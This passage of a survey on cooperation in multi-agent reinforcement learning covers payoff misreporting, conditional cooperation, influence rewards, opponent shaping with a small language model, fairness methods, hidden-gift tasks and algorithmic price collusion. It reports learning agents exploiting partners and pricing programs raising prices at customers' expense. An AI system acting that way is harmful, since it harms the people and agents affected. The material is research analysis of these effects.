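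A player can gain much more by acting as if its payoffs were different. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs of 10, 2, −5 and −10 become 1, 0.6, 0.25 and 0 after rescaling. If both players are honest, the total is largest when they cooperate, at 1.2. Suppose player 2 instead runs the rule as if exploiting player 1 were worth 1 to it and every other outcome −1. A payoff of −1 is outside the permitted range, but its only effect is to make player 2 less likely to become content after those outcomes. The totals that drive the process are then 1 when player 2 exploits player 1, 0 when player 1 exploits player 2, −0.4 for mutual cooperation and −0.75 for mutual defection. As a result, player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects most of the time, and gets −10 when this happens, although it could guarantee itself at least −5 by always defecting. A designer should therefore use the rule only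 where they control every agent or can verify its code.

### Judging a partner by one's own results

Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation in 2017 for agents whose partners may not cooperate. The agent has two fully trained policies, one cooperative and one selfish. It follows the cooperative policy while its own average reward stays above a threshold and the selfish policy when the average falls below it. The threshold is set between the reward the agent would earn with a cooperator and the reward it would earn with a defector.

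Relying on its own rewards is useful when an agent can't see what its partner does. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Fishery game, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1, but if an agent leaves them alone, they swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3 to its partner. Neither agent sees the other side, so each can tell that its partner has stopped cooperating only because fewer mature fish arrive.

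The agent needs only its own rewards during play, but Peysakhovich and Lerer train the cooperative policy in a simulator on the sum of both agents' rewards. The method therefore suits a designer who knows what both agents value but whose agent can't observe the other's rewards after deployment. It doesn't help an agent that has to discover from its own rewards what cooperation looks like.

The threshold is hard to set. In the same prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates averages 2 − 12d if its partner defects in a fraction d of rounds. With a threshold of −4, halfway between 2 and −10, the partner can defect half the time without triggering the selfish policy, averaging 6 while the agent averages −4. Raising the threshold to 1.4 limits the partner to defecting in 5 percent of rounds, which earns it 2.4 instead of the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

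But a high threshold causes false alarms if rewards vary. If the standard deviation is 4 per round, a cooperating pair needs 121 rounds to reduce the chance of an agent's average reward being below 1.4 to 5 percent, and about 12,000 rounds if it is 40.

An early false alarm can end cooperation permanently. Suppose both agents use a threshold of 1.4 and cooperate in the first round, but agent 1 happens to get 0 instead of 2. It defects in the second round and gets 10, while agent 2 gets −10. In the third round agent 1 cooperates again and agent 2 defects. Their averages are now 0 and 0.67, so both defect, get −5 each and never cooperate again.

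Peysakhovich and Lerer encountered this problem in a version of the video game Pong where an agent that scores gains 1 and its partner loses 2. Their method sustained cooperation in this game but did poorly in a riskier version, where the partner's loss was less frequent but larger, with the same average. Agents did better when they judged their partner by its actions instead of by their own rewards, but this requires them to observe those actions.

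### Rewarding influence

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, gives agents an extra reward for affecting what others do. The reward compares how likely agent 2 is to take each action b after agent 1's actual action a with how likely it would be on average over all the actions agent 1 might have taken:

influence = sum over b of P(b given a) · log(P(b given a) / P(b))

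Suppose agent 1 picks Top or Bottom with equal probability, and agent 2 plays Left 90 percent of the time after Top and 10 percent of the time after Bottom. Either choice by agent 1 then has an influence of 0.37. To calculate this, agent 1 needs agent 2's action probabilities but not its rewards. It can read the probabilities directly in a simulator or estimate them from observed behaviour.

In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, groups with this extra reward earned more in total than groups without it. In one run of Clean Up, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when apples were available. Jaques and colleagues suggest that an agent gains influence by giving others useful information, and that this leads to cooperation.

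However, the formula does not distinguish useful information from a threat. Influence is 0.37 in both Game A and Game B, and it would still be 0.37 if every change in player 2's behaviour made player 2 worse off. An agent that chases others away with its beam may also have a strong influence on them. The good results in these games are evidence that influence often helped there, but a designer who relies on it should measure what happens to the influenced agents.

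### Shaping a learner through repeated play

Model-free opponent shaping learns from experience, whereas LOLA predicts the other agent's next learning step. The shaper plays many episodes against an opponent that updates its policy between them, and it learns to maximise its own total reward over all of them. It can therefore learn to accept less reward in one episode to get more in later ones.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes how opponent-shaping methods developed. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) used one agent to play and another to choose the first agent's policy. Its formal state includes every player's parameters. SHAPER combined the two agents in one recurrent network, whose memory carries information from one episode to the next. ShapeLLM, the paper's own method, keeps this memory in a language model's prompt, which records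 the last pair of actions and how often each pair has occurred.

They tested it with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, playing 20 rounds per episode against a copy that learned in the ordinary way. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
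| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper got almost the highest possible reward. Its opponent got less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting, so it would probably learn to defect if it kept training against a fixed shaper. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, the same method helped both.

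The shaper learns only from its own reward, but its prompt lists both players' payoffs for every pair of actions. It therefore has information about the other player, while Garcia Segura and colleagues claim in their discussion that opponents with no knowledge of an agent could exploit it. Changing the layout of the payoff table or the order of the actions didn't prevent exploitation, but both versions still show the other player's payoffs. Removing those payoffs from the prompt would be a better test of the claim. In another control, one ordinary learner received a summary of earlier play, and both players still averaged 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the summary alone doesn't explain the exploitation.

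Garcia Segura and colleagues also got the shaper to promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by raising its reward for mutual cooperation above all its other rewards. The two players then received 5.88 and 2.86. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well. A shaper with that reward does best by cooperating even against a defector, because the total is then 4 instead of 2, so its opponent has no reason to stop defecting. When only mutual cooperation earns the bonus, the shaper still prefers to defect against a defector and can use defection to change its opponent's behaviour.

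### A fairness method with local information

Demir and colleagues present their local versions of inequity aversion and social value orientation as a way to avoid relying on global information, but each agent still copies the true reward traces of the agents it can see.

The researchers tested these versions in a Coin Game where a high-reward agent earned 1.5 per coin and a low-reward agent earned 0.5. When the other agent took one of their coins, the high-reward agent lost 3 and the low-reward agent lost 1. Over ten trials, selfish learners took coins of both colours and averaged about 0. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, and with the new version both agents learned to take only their own coins. However, each agent could see the entire grid, so it always had the other's current trace. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when that information is missing.

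Taking only one's own coins is also a questionable measure of cooperation here. If the two agents' rewards can be meaningfully added together, the high-reward agent adds 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to the total when it steals a coin, the same amount the low-reward agent would have earned from that coin. Refraining from theft raises the total only when the low-reward agent does it.

Commons Harvest is a better test of the local version, because each of the ten agents saw only an 11-by-11 window and relied on others for estimates about the rest. The new versions again did better than the originals, but Demir and colleagues made two other changes besides restricting agents to local information. They put each agent's trace on its own scale and gave different types of agents different weights. In the Coin Game, for example, they multiplied the inequity-aversion weights by 4 for the low-reward agent and by 12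 for the high-reward one. Testing the new scales and weights with full access to everyone's traces would show how much performance the agents lose by having only local information.

### When nobody sees the helpful act

In the experiments so far, an agent could notice the effects of another's help. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study a task where it can't tell that anyone has helped. Two agents on a small grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn this shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it so that the second can pick it up. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so when it finds the key, it doesn't know whether the other agent has already used it.

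An agent loses no reward by dropping the key, so this isn't a social dilemma. The task is hard because agents must learn which action led to the shared reward, which arrives only after the other agent has found the key, reached its door and opened it.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms with ten random seeds each, running 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Several of the algorithms were designed for teams and use information from all the agents during training, but some of these did particularly badly and stopped reliably opening even their own doors. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

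Showing each agent its own last action helped. The agents' networks had memory, so an agent could now remember having dropped the key when the shared reward arrived. Agents that used a plain policy gradient then succeeded much more often than random ones, although their results varied widely. The other algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested with this information still failed, including a version of PPO. They suspect PPO's limit on the size of each update but haven't established the cause.

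They then added a correction to the policy gradient because the shared reward depends on a partner that is also learning. A simplified version, *self-correction*, uses only the agent's own policy and gave the most consistent results of the versions they compared. Two versions of LOLA reached similar median success rates by the end of training but were less stable. The derivation is hard to assess because it differentiates the shared reward, which is a fixed number, on the grounds that the partner's prediction of it changes. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the correction than the theorem is. The method also requires the agent to know which part of its reward is shared and which is its own.

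These results suggest that when agents fail to cooperate, it is worth checking what information each agent has about its own past actions before giving it access to other agents' rewards.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs can cooperate at their customers' expense. In their main experiment, two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each used Q-learning on its own profits and saw both firms' prices from the previous round. The firms did not see each other's profits or exchange messages.

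The firms learned to charge well above the competitive price. Their profits typically rose 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the experimenters forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This pattern of punishment and forgiveness sustains cooperation in a repeated game.

In the Cournot market in the experiment by Huck and colleagues, such cooperation harms the firms' customers. If the four firms produce 49.5 units in total instead of the 79.2 in the one-shot equilibrium, their joint profit rises by about 880. Their customers lose about 1,910, because they buy less and pay 50.5 per unit instead of 20.8. A rule that maximizes the agents' total reward would choose the lower output, since no agent's reward includes the customers' losses.

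Later researchers have questioned how far Calvano and colleagues' result applies to real markets. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that the result also depends on how the programs learn. An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. When the programs also calculated what other prices would have earned them, prices fell to near the competitive level. These programs still did not use their rivals' profits, but they made fuller use of their own profit functions. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that programs may get stuck at high prices because they explore too little, without having learned to punish price cuts.

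Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that independent learners can sustain either competitive or collusive outcomes, so theory doesn't settle which will occur. There is some evidence from an actual market. Assad and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in the stations' pricing behaviour. In areas with two competing stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did.
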